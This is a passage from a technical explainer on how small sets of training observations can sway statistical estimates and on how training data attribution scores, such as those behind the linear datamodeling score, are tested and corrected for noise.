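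Reversals can also happen in data with no such outliers. Broderick and colleagues show that sensitivity depends on the size of the estimate relative to $\sigma$, the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt N$. If the influences follow a bell curve, their formula implies that dropping the worst 1% of observations moves the estimate by about $0.027\sigma$, or $0.027\sqrt N$ standard errors. That is 3.4 standard errors for 16,500 observations and 27 for a million. An estimate 20 standard errors from zero is highly significant, but dropping 1% of a million observations could reverse it even without outliers. Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep fragile results but be more cautious about applying them to other populations.

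The same search works for rankings of language models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Dropping 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model, and refitting confirmed the change. The ranking's sensitivity to dropped votes depends on the gap between the models' scores. When two models are almost tied, a few votes can decide their order without being unusual, and the search doesn't test whether they are.

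### Sets that the search misses

Adding up separate influences can fail even in a regression with one feature. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 points with a slope of −1, then added one point so far away that it pulled the fitted slope to almost +1. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the distant point, so that point had a tiny residual and therefore a tiny influence score. As a result, the search dropped an ordinary point instead of the distant one.

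Several outliers can also hide each other. In another example, ten points out of 1,010 changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Dropping one of them left nine others holding the line in place, so the search chose a mixture of outliers and ordinary points and missed the reversal. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give a formula for identical points. Removing all $c$ copies of a point with leverage $h$ has

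$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one copy. For three copies with a leverage of 0.3 each, that is 21 times.

A greedy search does better by dropping the most influential observation, refitting, and repeating. It found all ten outliers and was the only method to pass every test that Huang, Burt and colleagues ran. But it isn't guaranteed to find the most influential set. Hu and colleagues point out that if the most influential single observation isn't part of that set, the search makes a mistake at the first step and can't undo it.

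### An exact formula for removing a set

None of these searches determines whether the set it finds is unusual. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, propose a test for least-squares regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. They start with an exact formula for the change in the coefficients when a set $S$ is removed:

$$\Delta(S) = \hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-S} = \big(X_{-S}^\top X_{-S}\big)^{-1} X_S^\top r_S.$$

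$X_S$ holds the features of the removed observations, $r_S$ their residuals in the full regression, and $X_{-S}$ the features of the remaining observations. With a single feature $x_i$ and no intercept, this becomes

$$\Delta(S) = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i\notin S} x_i^2}.$$

The numerator adds up how much the removed observations pull on the fitted line, and the denominator measures how firmly the remaining observations hold it in place. An average is a regression in which every $x_i$ is 1, so the formula also applies to the earlier example of the numbers 0, 0, 8 and 8. The two eights each have a residual of 4 and two observations remain, so removing both eights lowers the average by $8/2 = 4$.

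The formula also makes an exact search possible in the one-feature case. Suppose someone guesses that the largest influence is $\lambda$. Rearranging the formula shows that a set beats the guess if

$$\sum_{i\in S}\big(x_i r_i + \lambda x_i^2\big) > \lambda\sum_{i} x_i^2.$$

The left side is a sum of separate scores, so the best set for this guess is the $k$ highest-scoring observations. That set's influence becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops rising. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig use this kind of procedure, called Dinkelbach's method, and prove that it finds the best set in univariate settings such as estimating the average effect in a randomised trial.

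### Why the tails decide

A simple test for a single observation would assume that influences follow a bell curve and apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of observations. In slides for their paper, Konrad and Kuschnig give such p-values for the most influential household in each of seven trials of small loans. They range from 0.000004 to 0.0023, and none is significant after the correction. But a bell curve is a poor assumption for business profits. The lowest p-value, 0.000004, is for the Mexican trial. Under a bell curve, a household in that trial with 108 times the typical influence would have a p-value of practically zero.

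Extreme value theory replaces this assumption. The central limit theorem says that averages of many independent values approach a bell curve. Extreme value theory says that their maximum, suitably rescaled, can approach only three kinds of distribution. Konrad and Kuschnig rule out the Weibull distribution, which applies to bounded values, because influence has no upper limit. That leaves two:

- The *Gumbel* distribution applies when large values become rare exponentially fast or faster, as in a bell curve.
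- The *Fréchet* distribution applies when large values become rare only polynomially. Doubling a high threshold then divides the share of values above it by $2^{\xi}$, where a smaller $\xi$ means a heavier tail.

With location $a$, scale $b$ and $z = (x-a)/b$, the probability that the maximum reaches $x$ is

$$p_{\text{Gumbel}} = 1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-z}\big), \qquad p_{\text{Fréchet}} = 1-\exp\!\big(-(1+z/\xi)^{-\xi}\big).$$

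The p-value depends heavily on whether the maximum is modeled with a Gumbel or a Fréchet distribution. A maximum ten scale units above the location has a p-value of 0.00005 under Gumbel and about 0.009 under Fréchet with $\xi = 3.4$.

Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the right distribution for the maximum influence depends on the size of the set and on the data. If the set keeps a fixed size as the dataset grows, a single very large product $x_i r_i$ can dominate its total. The maximum influence then follows a Fréchet distribution if the features or residuals have polynomial tails, and the heavier tail determines $\xi$. If neither has a polynomial tail, the distribution is Gumbel. The distribution is also Gumbel if the set grows with the dataset but becomes an ever smaller share of it, and the products have finite variance, because the total then contains many products and no single one dominates.

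An actual dataset has only one size, so the analyst can't tell from it whether six observations out of 506 are a fixed-size set or a growing one, and has to choose. That choice can change the p-value by a factor of hundreds. The argument for growing sets also applies the central limit theorem to observations that the search picked for being extreme. Konrad and Kuschnig acknowledge that candidate sets depend on each other and leave a fuller treatment to later work.

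### From the maximum to a p-value

The test has three steps:

1. Estimate how heavy the tails of the features and residuals are, and choose Gumbel or Fréchet.
2. Set aside the suspected set, split the other observations into $M$ blocks, and find the most influential set in each block. Fit $a$ and $b$ to these block maxima. For a Gumbel distribution, add $b\ln M$ to $a$, because the full dataset offers more chances for a large value than one block does.
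3. Calculate the probability that the maximum would be at least as large as the observed influence.

Konrad and Kuschnig apply the test to a published finding that rugged terrain goes with higher incomes in Africa, although it usually goes with lower incomes. Removing the Seychelles and the Comoros changes the coefficient by 0.061. The fitted values are $a = 0.028$ and $b = 0.006$, so $z = 5.5$ and $p \approx 0.004$.

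The adjustment in step 2 treats the maximum of the full dataset as the largest of the block maxima. This is correct for single observations as long as the analyst measures every influence on the full regression, since an observation has about 20 times as much influence on a regression fitted to a twentieth of the data. It is wrong for larger sets because the most influential set can combine observations from different blocks.

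For example, if the engineer splits the 100,000 noise scores into 20 blocks, the ten highest scores within any one block add up to about 34, compared with 39 for the ten highest overall. A null distribution centred near 34 would give the overall top ten a p-value of roughly 0.01, even though the scores are pure noise. Konrad and Kuschnig don't address this problem, so their p-values for larger sets need more caution than those for single observations.

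### Simulations and applications

Konrad and Kuschnig simulated 1,000 datasets at each of ten sizes, from 20 to 1,000 observations, and estimated $1/\xi$ for the maximum influence. The theory predicts 0 when both the features and the residuals follow a bell curve, and 0.2 when either has the heavier tail they chose. With 1,000 observations, the estimates averaged 0.01 when both followed a bell curve and 0.21 when both had the heavier tail. When only one had the heavier tail, the averages were 0.16 and 0.17, so convergence to 0.2 is slower in those cases.

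Fitting to block maxima recovered the location well but slightly underestimated the scale, which makes p-values too small. Konrad and Kuschnig describe the test as conservative, but they don't report how often the complete procedure gives $p < 0.05$ on data with no excessive influence.

These are some of their results on real data:

| Coefficient | Observations removed | Before | After | p-value |
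|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrows' head size and leg-bone length | 1 of 1,295 | 0.011 | 0.219 | below 0.001 |
| Crime and Boston house prices | 6 of 506 | −0.108 | −0.035 | 0.001 |
| "Other" race, law school data | 17 of 20,800 | −0.041 | −0.022 | 0.019 |
| "Other" race, law school data | 77 of 20,800 | −0.041 | 0.112 | not significant |
| Being male, income data | 325 of 32,561 | 0.062 | 0.099 | not significant |

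In the law school data, removing 77 students reverses the sign of the coefficient, but their influence is not unusual under the test. The group in question has only 378 students, and the 77 are about a fifth of them. Removing 17 students does not change the sign, but the test shows that their influence is unusually large for so few students. A set can therefore overturn a conclusion without being unusually influential, and vice versa.

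For the Seychelles alone, Konrad and Kuschnig report a p-value below $10^{-16}$. Their printed values of $a$ and $b$ imply about 0.0000007, which leads to the same conclusion. The discrepancy is larger for a set of four observations in a crime dataset, where the paper reports a p-value of 0.49 but the printed values imply one below 0.01 under Gumbel. Any particular result is therefore worth recalculating before relying on it.

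The test supports the claim that the Seychelles has more influence than the pattern in the other countries would suggest. Konrad and Kuschnig go further and say that it decisively resolves the dispute over African terrain, but the test doesn't show why the Seychelles is so influential or which version of the regression is right. The influential sparrow may be a recording error, since its two measurements would look normal if swapped, while an influential country may be a real exception. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend investigating the cause, reporting the results with and without the influential set, and correcting for multiple testing if the analyst tries several set sizes or coefficients.

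An imperfect greedy search can bias the p-value in either direction. If the search misses the best sets within the blocks, the null distribution is too low and the p-value too small, whereas missing the best set in the full data makes the observed influence too low and the p-value too large.

### What deep networks would require

The theory covers least squares, with or without a penalty on large coefficients, and assumes that features and residuals are independent. Konrad and Kuschnig leave other models to future work. For deep networks, no exact formula gives the effect of removing a set of examples, and retraining adds noise to every measured effect. The engineer could apply the test to a linear model fitted to a network's internal features, but the test would not measure how each picture shaped those features. Applying it to a datamodel would test for unusual training runs instead of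 unusual pictures, because each observation in that regression is a training run.

Related work on neural networks covers only parts of the problem. Hu and colleagues tried the greedy search on a small network trained on handwritten digits, averaging over five seeds. It found sets with greater influence than those found by a one-pass ranking, but they didn't test whether those sets were unusual. Panda and colleagues test a subset chosen in advance, so their hypothesis test doesn't account for a search over all subsets.

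*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the more general approach of comparing a result with results from randomised versions of the model or data. The p-value has the same form as in Liu and colleagues' membership test, with randomised results in place of unseen texts. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.048 with 20 randomised versions and about 0.01 with 100. Even this many versions would take a lot of compute if each needs a new set of training runs.

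An engineer who has already trained 2,000 networks on random subsets can apply this idea without further training by using a permutation test like the one suggested earlier for f-INE's thresholds. She shuffles the query's outputs among the runs and records the largest of the 50,000 differences in means. Repeating this 999 times gives a null distribution for the maximum that doesn't rely on a bell curve or extreme value theory. If each run had its own random subset and seed, the p-value is valid for the null hypothesis that no picture affects the query.

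This null hypothesis is different from Konrad and Kuschnig's. Rejecting it means that at least one picture matters, not that the top picture matters unusually much. To test whether the top picture is unusually influential, the engineer would need to know how much the true effects of ordinary pictures vary, apart from training noise.

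## The linear datamodeling score: measuring attribution accuracy with few retrainings

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, measures how well influence scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. It tests all the scores together, which avoids having to retrain without each training example in turn. LDS has become the standard measure of attribution accuracy, but it is an estimate and has errors too.

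### A small worked ranking

To compute the LDS for one query, the engineer draws $M$ random subsets of the same size, often half of the training set. For each subset, she adds up the scores of the pictures in it to get a prediction, then trains classifiers on the subset to get the actual output. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the two, which compares only their rankings. Suppose she uses five subsets, and a positive score means that a picture raises the margin:

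| Subset | Sum of scores | Rank | Average margin | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 | 2 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 3 | 0.7 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.3 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| E | −0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5(5^2-1)} = 0.80.$$

The published figure is usually an average over hundreds or thousands of queries.

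Doubling every score would leave the ranking and the LDS unchanged. Adding the same number to every score would also leave them unchanged, because all the subsets are the same size. The LDS can therefore show only whether a picture helps more than other pictures do, not whether it helps or harms.

### How training noise lowers the score

Let $F(S)$ be the query's average output over all possible seeds after training on subset $S$, and let $G(S)$ be the sum of the scores. The engineer wants the correlation $\rho$ between $G$ and $F$, but she can only average $R$ runs per subset. If one run has noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, this average has noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. The noise has nothing to do with the scores, so it leaves the covariance with $G$ unchanged and only inflates the variance of the outputs. Vary and colleagues write the correlation that she actually measures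 as

$$\rho_R = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(G,F)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(G)\,\big(\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R\big)}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2},$$

where $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of $F$ between subsets. Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. With the median noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as:

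| Task | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| QNLI, question answering | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| WikiText-2, language modelling | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

More subsets don't help, because the formula already assumes infinitely many.

Researchers use very different numbers of seeds. The benchmark in the software library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) used 100 subsets with between 5 and 100 seeds each, and 20 for CIFAR-10. They used as many seeds as their computing resources allowed because the LDS rose as they added seeds, as the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.40 would score 0.31 with five seeds, higher than a method with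 a true correlation of 0.50 tested with one seed. Comparing methods on the same retrained models is fairer because noise then reduces their correlations on each query by the same factor.

### Subtracting the noise

Vary and colleagues remove the attenuation by estimating the noise variance:

1. Train at least two models with different seeds on each subset.
2. Calculate the variance of the outputs within each subset, and average it over the subsets. This estimates $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.
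3. Calculate the variance between the subsets' average outputs, and subtract the estimate of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$. This leaves an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$.
4. Use this smaller variance when calculating the correlation.

Suppose the engineer trains two models per subset and measures a correlation of 0.303. The average outputs have a variance of 2.715 between subsets, and the noise variance is 3.43. Subtracting half the noise variance from 2.715 leaves 1.00, so the corrected correlation is $0.303 \times \sqrt{2.715} \approx 0.50$. Two models per subset are enough because step 2 pools all the subsets, and a hundred pairs of runs give a good estimate of the noise even though a single pair gives a very rough one.

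The correction also magnifies any sampling error in the 0.303. With few subsets, the estimate of $\sigma_F^2$ can be negative, and the published algorithm then returns a correlation of zero. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues instead kept the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the observed variance. This avoids extreme results but can leave some attenuation on queries where $\lambda/R$ is above 3.

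Without the correction, an engineer with a fixed budget of $N$ runs must choose between more seeds and more subsets. Vary and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-1/3}$ if the engineer chooses well, and at least as fast as $N^{-1/2}$ with the correction. If those rates are typical, halving the error takes eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 seeds.

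Dividing the corrected correlation by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/5}$ restores the attenuation expected with five seeds, so the result can be compared with published five-seed scores. On the three tasks, this reproduced the five-seed score from two seeds per subset with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrainings. If both approaches needed the same number of subsets, there would be 2.5 times fewer retrainings.

### Converting between correlations

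The noise correction works on the Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves, whereas the LDS uses ranks. If $G$ and $F$ jointly follow a bell curve, the two correlations are related by

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right).$$

If the data follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.50 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.48, and the two never differ by more than 0.018. Across 220 combinations of dataset, attribution method and number of models, Vary and colleagues found the measured difference to be within 0.006 of what a bell curve would give. The fit was worst on WikiText-2, where departures from a bell curve grew as they averaged more seeds.

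### Too few subsets

Spearman correlations computed from a small number of subsets are also too low on average, even without training noise, because a rank among a few subsets is only a rough measure of where a subset stands among all possible ones. The bias is

$$\frac{3(\tau-\rho)}{M+1},$$

where $\rho$ is now the true Spearman correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which compares the subsets in pairs. For a Pearson correlation of 0.50 and a bell curve, $\rho$ is 0.48 and $\tau$ is 0.33. The bias is then −0.09 with four subsets, −0.014 with 32 and −0.004 with 100. For one query, this is tiny compared with the sampling error. But averaging over 2,000 queries reduces the sampling error and leaves the bias as it was, so the bias can become the larger problem.

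Vary and colleagues correct it with a formula that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(M+1)\hat\rho - 3\hat\tau}{M-2}.$$

They tested the correction for TRAK on CIFAR-10, using the score from all 300 subsets as the reference. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2%.

The four-subset result required 160 training runs because Vary and colleagues averaged 40 seeds for each subset. They also averaged the result over 2,000 queries. The 3.2% error is relative to the 300 subsets, so it doesn't include the error from sampling those subsets. The correction also helped with five seeds per subset, but the reference in that case used the same five seeds and had the same attenuation.

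### Forecasting a larger ensemble

Influence scores also vary with the model that produced them, and averaging scores from several models usually raises the LDS. If $c$ is the ratio of this noise to the signal in the scores, averaging over $E$ models divides the noise variance by $E$. The engineer can therefore measure the LDS with $K$ models and forecast it for a larger number:

$$\rho_E \approx \rho_K\sqrt{\frac{1+c/K}{1+c/E}}.$$

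To estimate $c$, she compares the predictions of different models for the same subsets. The signal cancels in the difference between two models' predictions, leaving only noise. Suppose two models give a correlation of 0.30 and $c = 4$. The forecast correlation is then 0.44 for ten models and 0.52 for an unlimited number, so it is worth computing scores for eight more models but not for a thousand more.

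Forecasts from two models were within 0.008 of the measured LDS on all three tasks, except for the single-model version of TRAK on CIFAR-10. Its scores were so noisy that Vary and colleagues started from five models.

All these corrections assume that the retraining seeds are independent of the seeds behind the influence scores, and the proofs also assume that the results for different subsets are independent. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues reused the same 20 seeds for every subset. They subtracted each seed's average effect, but a seed can still affect some subsets more than others, so the proofs don't strictly apply.

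### What bootstrap intervals cover

Bae and colleagues report 95% *bootstrap* intervals for the LDS. To build one, the engineer draws 100 subsets with replacement from the 100 she used, recomputes the LDS, repeats this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the LDS depends on which subsets she drew. If every subset has its own seeds, it also reflects variation from training noise.

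However, it doesn't correct the attenuation. With a true correlation of 0.50 on CIFAR-10 and five seeds, the interval is centred near 0.39, and adding subsets narrows it around that value. It also treats the influence scores as fixed, although a new set of TRAK models would give different scores.

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also reports bootstrap intervals for a rank correlation aggregated over queries. The meaning of such an interval depends on whether the bootstrap resampled subsets or queries. Resampling queries shows how the average might change with other test images, with the training runs held fixed.

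Treating the queries as independent can also make the interval much too narrow, because they share training runs. If the errors in the LDS of different queries have an average correlation of $r$, the standard error of the average over $Q$ queries is

$$\sqrt{1+(Q-1)r}$$

times what it would be for independent queries. With 2,000 queries, a correlation of just 0.01 makes it 4.6 times larger, and a correlation of 0.05 makes it ten times larger. The correlation was probably low in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Vary and colleagues, since averaging over queries reduced the variance so much that bias dominated.

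The engineer can avoid the problem by resampling whole subsets, keeping all of a subset's seeds and queries together, and applying the corrections to each resample. To compare two attribution methods, she should compute both scores on the same resamples and build an interval for their difference, because the two scores share much of their error.

### What a high score leaves open

The LDS tests sums of thousands of scores, so it is a weak test of any single score. Suppose the murky dog-and-fish picture accounts for 1% of the variance in the query's output between random halves of the data, which is 500 times the average picture's share. If a method gave this picture a score of zero and every other picture the right score, its predictions would still have a correlation of 0.995 with the actual outputs.

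Testing the scores on single removals instead would be difficult. When Bae and colleagues computed the LDS with one example removed from each training set, it dropped sharply for every method they tried. They conclude that the effect of removing one example may be too hard to measure. A rough calculation supports this. If the effects of 50,000 pictures simply add up, removing one picture at random produces 12,500 times less variance in the output than training on random halves. With the same training noise as before, $\lambda$ rises from 3.43 to about 43,000, and even perfect scores would have a correlation of only 0.01 with outputs averaged over five seeds. Raising that to 0.50 would take about 14,000 seeds for each picture removed. Neither the drop nor a high LDS on random halves is therefore evidence of whether the scores are right for single pictures.

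The LDS also has a different estimand from leave-one-out influence. The scores that best predict outputs on random halves are average marginal effects at $p = 0.5$. If two copies of the murky picture each have a leave-one-out influence of zero, a method that correctly reports zero for both will have a lower LDS than one that reports half the full effect for each. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library with a built-in LDS test, relies on the assumption that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects, which is false for copies.

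The LDS can also underestimate the accuracy of a surrogate that represents interactions, because it tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* reports that, on a task with eight groups of training data, a kernel surrogate's predictions correlated at 0.738 with the actual outputs. Reducing the surrogate to one score per group gave an LDS of 0.386.

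### Removal tests with matched controls

A removal test checks the top of the ranking, which is the part most people use. For each of 100 test examples that their models classified correctly, Bae and colleagues removed the highest-scoring training examples and retrained to see whether the prediction became wrong. For comparison, they removed random training examples from the test example's class. On CIFAR-10, their own method, SOURCE, had the best results in this test but not the highest LDS, so the two measures can favour different methods.

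Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, used removal tests with random controls of the same size in a study of brain imaging and blood chemistry. They trained regression models to predict the ages of 40,000 nominally healthy people. If such a model overestimates the ages of patients with a disease, researchers take the gap as a sign of the disease. Snel and Schulz measured how well the gap separated patients from matched healthy people by *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two groups' means divided by their standard deviation. They then estimated each training subject's influence on this measure and retrained without the 10% of subjects whose removal should raise it most:

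| Disease | Cohen's d, nobody removed | 10% removed at random | Top-ranked 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.871 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.601 | 0.603 | 1.439 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.359 | 0.358 | 0.919 |

The random removals show that having less training data doesn't explain the improvement. Selection doesn't explain it either, because Snel and Schulz computed the influence scores on half of the patients and healthy controls and measured Cohen's d on the other half.

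They repeated the experiment with ten seeds and compared the two kinds of removal within each seed. For multiple sclerosis, with only 84 patients in the evaluation half, Cohen's d had a standard deviation of about 0.15 across seeds. The difference between the two removals had a standard deviation of 0.03, because both used the same patients. The difference was positive in every seed, but all the seeds drew on one biobank, so they aren't ten independent replications.

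Comparing against the removal of a random group of the same size rules out only the effect of size. The top-ranked subjects may share some property, such as unusual measurements, and removing people for that property alone might work as well. Snel and Schulz also didn't compare their ranking with conventional influence rankings, which target the model's loss. Their best explanation is that some of the "healthy" subjects had undiagnosed disease. In the diabetes experiment, the top-ranked subjects had higher levels of HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar that was not in the model's data. For kidney disease, however, the top-ranked subjects differed from the others most in ethnicity, and Snel and Schulz can't say whether this reflects a clinical signal or a fairness problem.

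The scores themselves were accurate in this study. Exact leave-one-out retraining selected almost the same people, with fewer than 50 differences among roughly 4,000. But the models were ridge regressions, which have no training noise, so the result doesn't carry over to deep networks.

### Checking someone else's scores

Data owners whose payment depends on influence scores may not trust the company that computes them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a way for an owner with little computing power to check the scores.

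The average squared error of the scores' predictions, measured by training models on a few random subsets, is hard for the owner to interpret. If the error is 0.22, the owner can't tell whether this is the best that additive scores can do or whether honestly computed scores would have had an error of 0.022. If the company halved every score to halve its payments, the squared error would be only somewhat larger, and the LDS would not change.

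The owner therefore needs to compare the error with the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve. Saunshi and colleagues' method can estimate this minimum without fitting a datamodel, but for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ it takes a number of training runs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. Karchmer and colleagues shift most of this work to the company:

1. The owner sends the company a list of random subsets and seeds, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
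2. The company trains a model on each subset and returns all the models along with its influence scores.
3. The owner repeats the marked training runs and rejects the scores if any model doesn't match.
4. If they all match, the owner uses the company's models to estimate the error of the scores and the lowest possible error, and accepts the scores if the two are close.

The spot checks will probably catch the company if it falsifies many models, and falsifying only a few hardly changes the estimates. To keep the probability of failure below $\delta$, the owner needs a number of training runs proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, however large the dataset is.

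The guarantee assumes that the output is bounded and that a fixed seed determines it completely. The owner must also be able to recognise two runs as equivalent. An honest company can fail the test if it uses an approximation such as influence functions and the tolerance is too strict.

A more serious limitation for an individual owner is that the guarantee limits only the combined error of all the scores. If each picture has a 50% chance of inclusion, and each score is defined as half of the picture's average marginal effect, the excess error equals the sum of the squared errors in the scores. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one owner's score could be wrong by 0.1 if all the others were right. Guaranteeing each score to within 0.01 requires $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, which means $1/\varepsilon^2 = 100$ million runs, ignoring constants. An owner who cares about only one picture should instead estimate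 its effect with a difference in means, which takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ runs.

### From small models to large ones

Most researchers cannot retrain a large language model on hundreds of subsets, so they often measure influence on a smaller model and assume the results carry over. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models of different sizes on ten training sets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tasks where the small models did no better than random guessing. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters, were less reliable on two question-answering benchmarks, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

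With only ten training sets, even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. Most of the sets also came from entirely different sources, such as Wikipedia, and changes that large are easier to detect than the removal of a few documents.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested individual scores, using TRAK on image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores from the largest model predicted that model's outputs with an LDS of 0.21, and scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted them with an LDS of at least 0.19. Training noise in the large model lowers both figures by about the same factor, so using the small models lost only about a tenth of the accuracy. But an LDS of 0.21 is already low, and Khaddaj and colleagues warn that better attribution methods might lose more accuracy with small models.

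Other results suggest that scores carry over imperfectly. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used influence rankings from OLMo2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to choose which training examples to rewrite for three other models. The rankings remained useful, but their effect was weaker or stronger than that of the model's own ranking, depending on the model and the stage of training. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that results from small models carried over much better when those models were trained with very low learning rates.

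These findings are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, whose rankings of text blocks didn't carry over even between runs of the same model. Lee and colleagues scored nearly interchangeable blocks within single runs, while Khaddaj and colleagues mostly compared whole training sets. Small models are therefore a reasonable guide to which kinds of data a large model needs, but a much weaker guide to which particular documents shaped one of its answers.

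For models too large to retrain, *Bergson* offers a different test. It uses synthetic facts and measures how well the scores retrieve training texts that logically imply the answer. A method can do well on this test by finding relevant texts, even if removing those texts would not change the model's answer.
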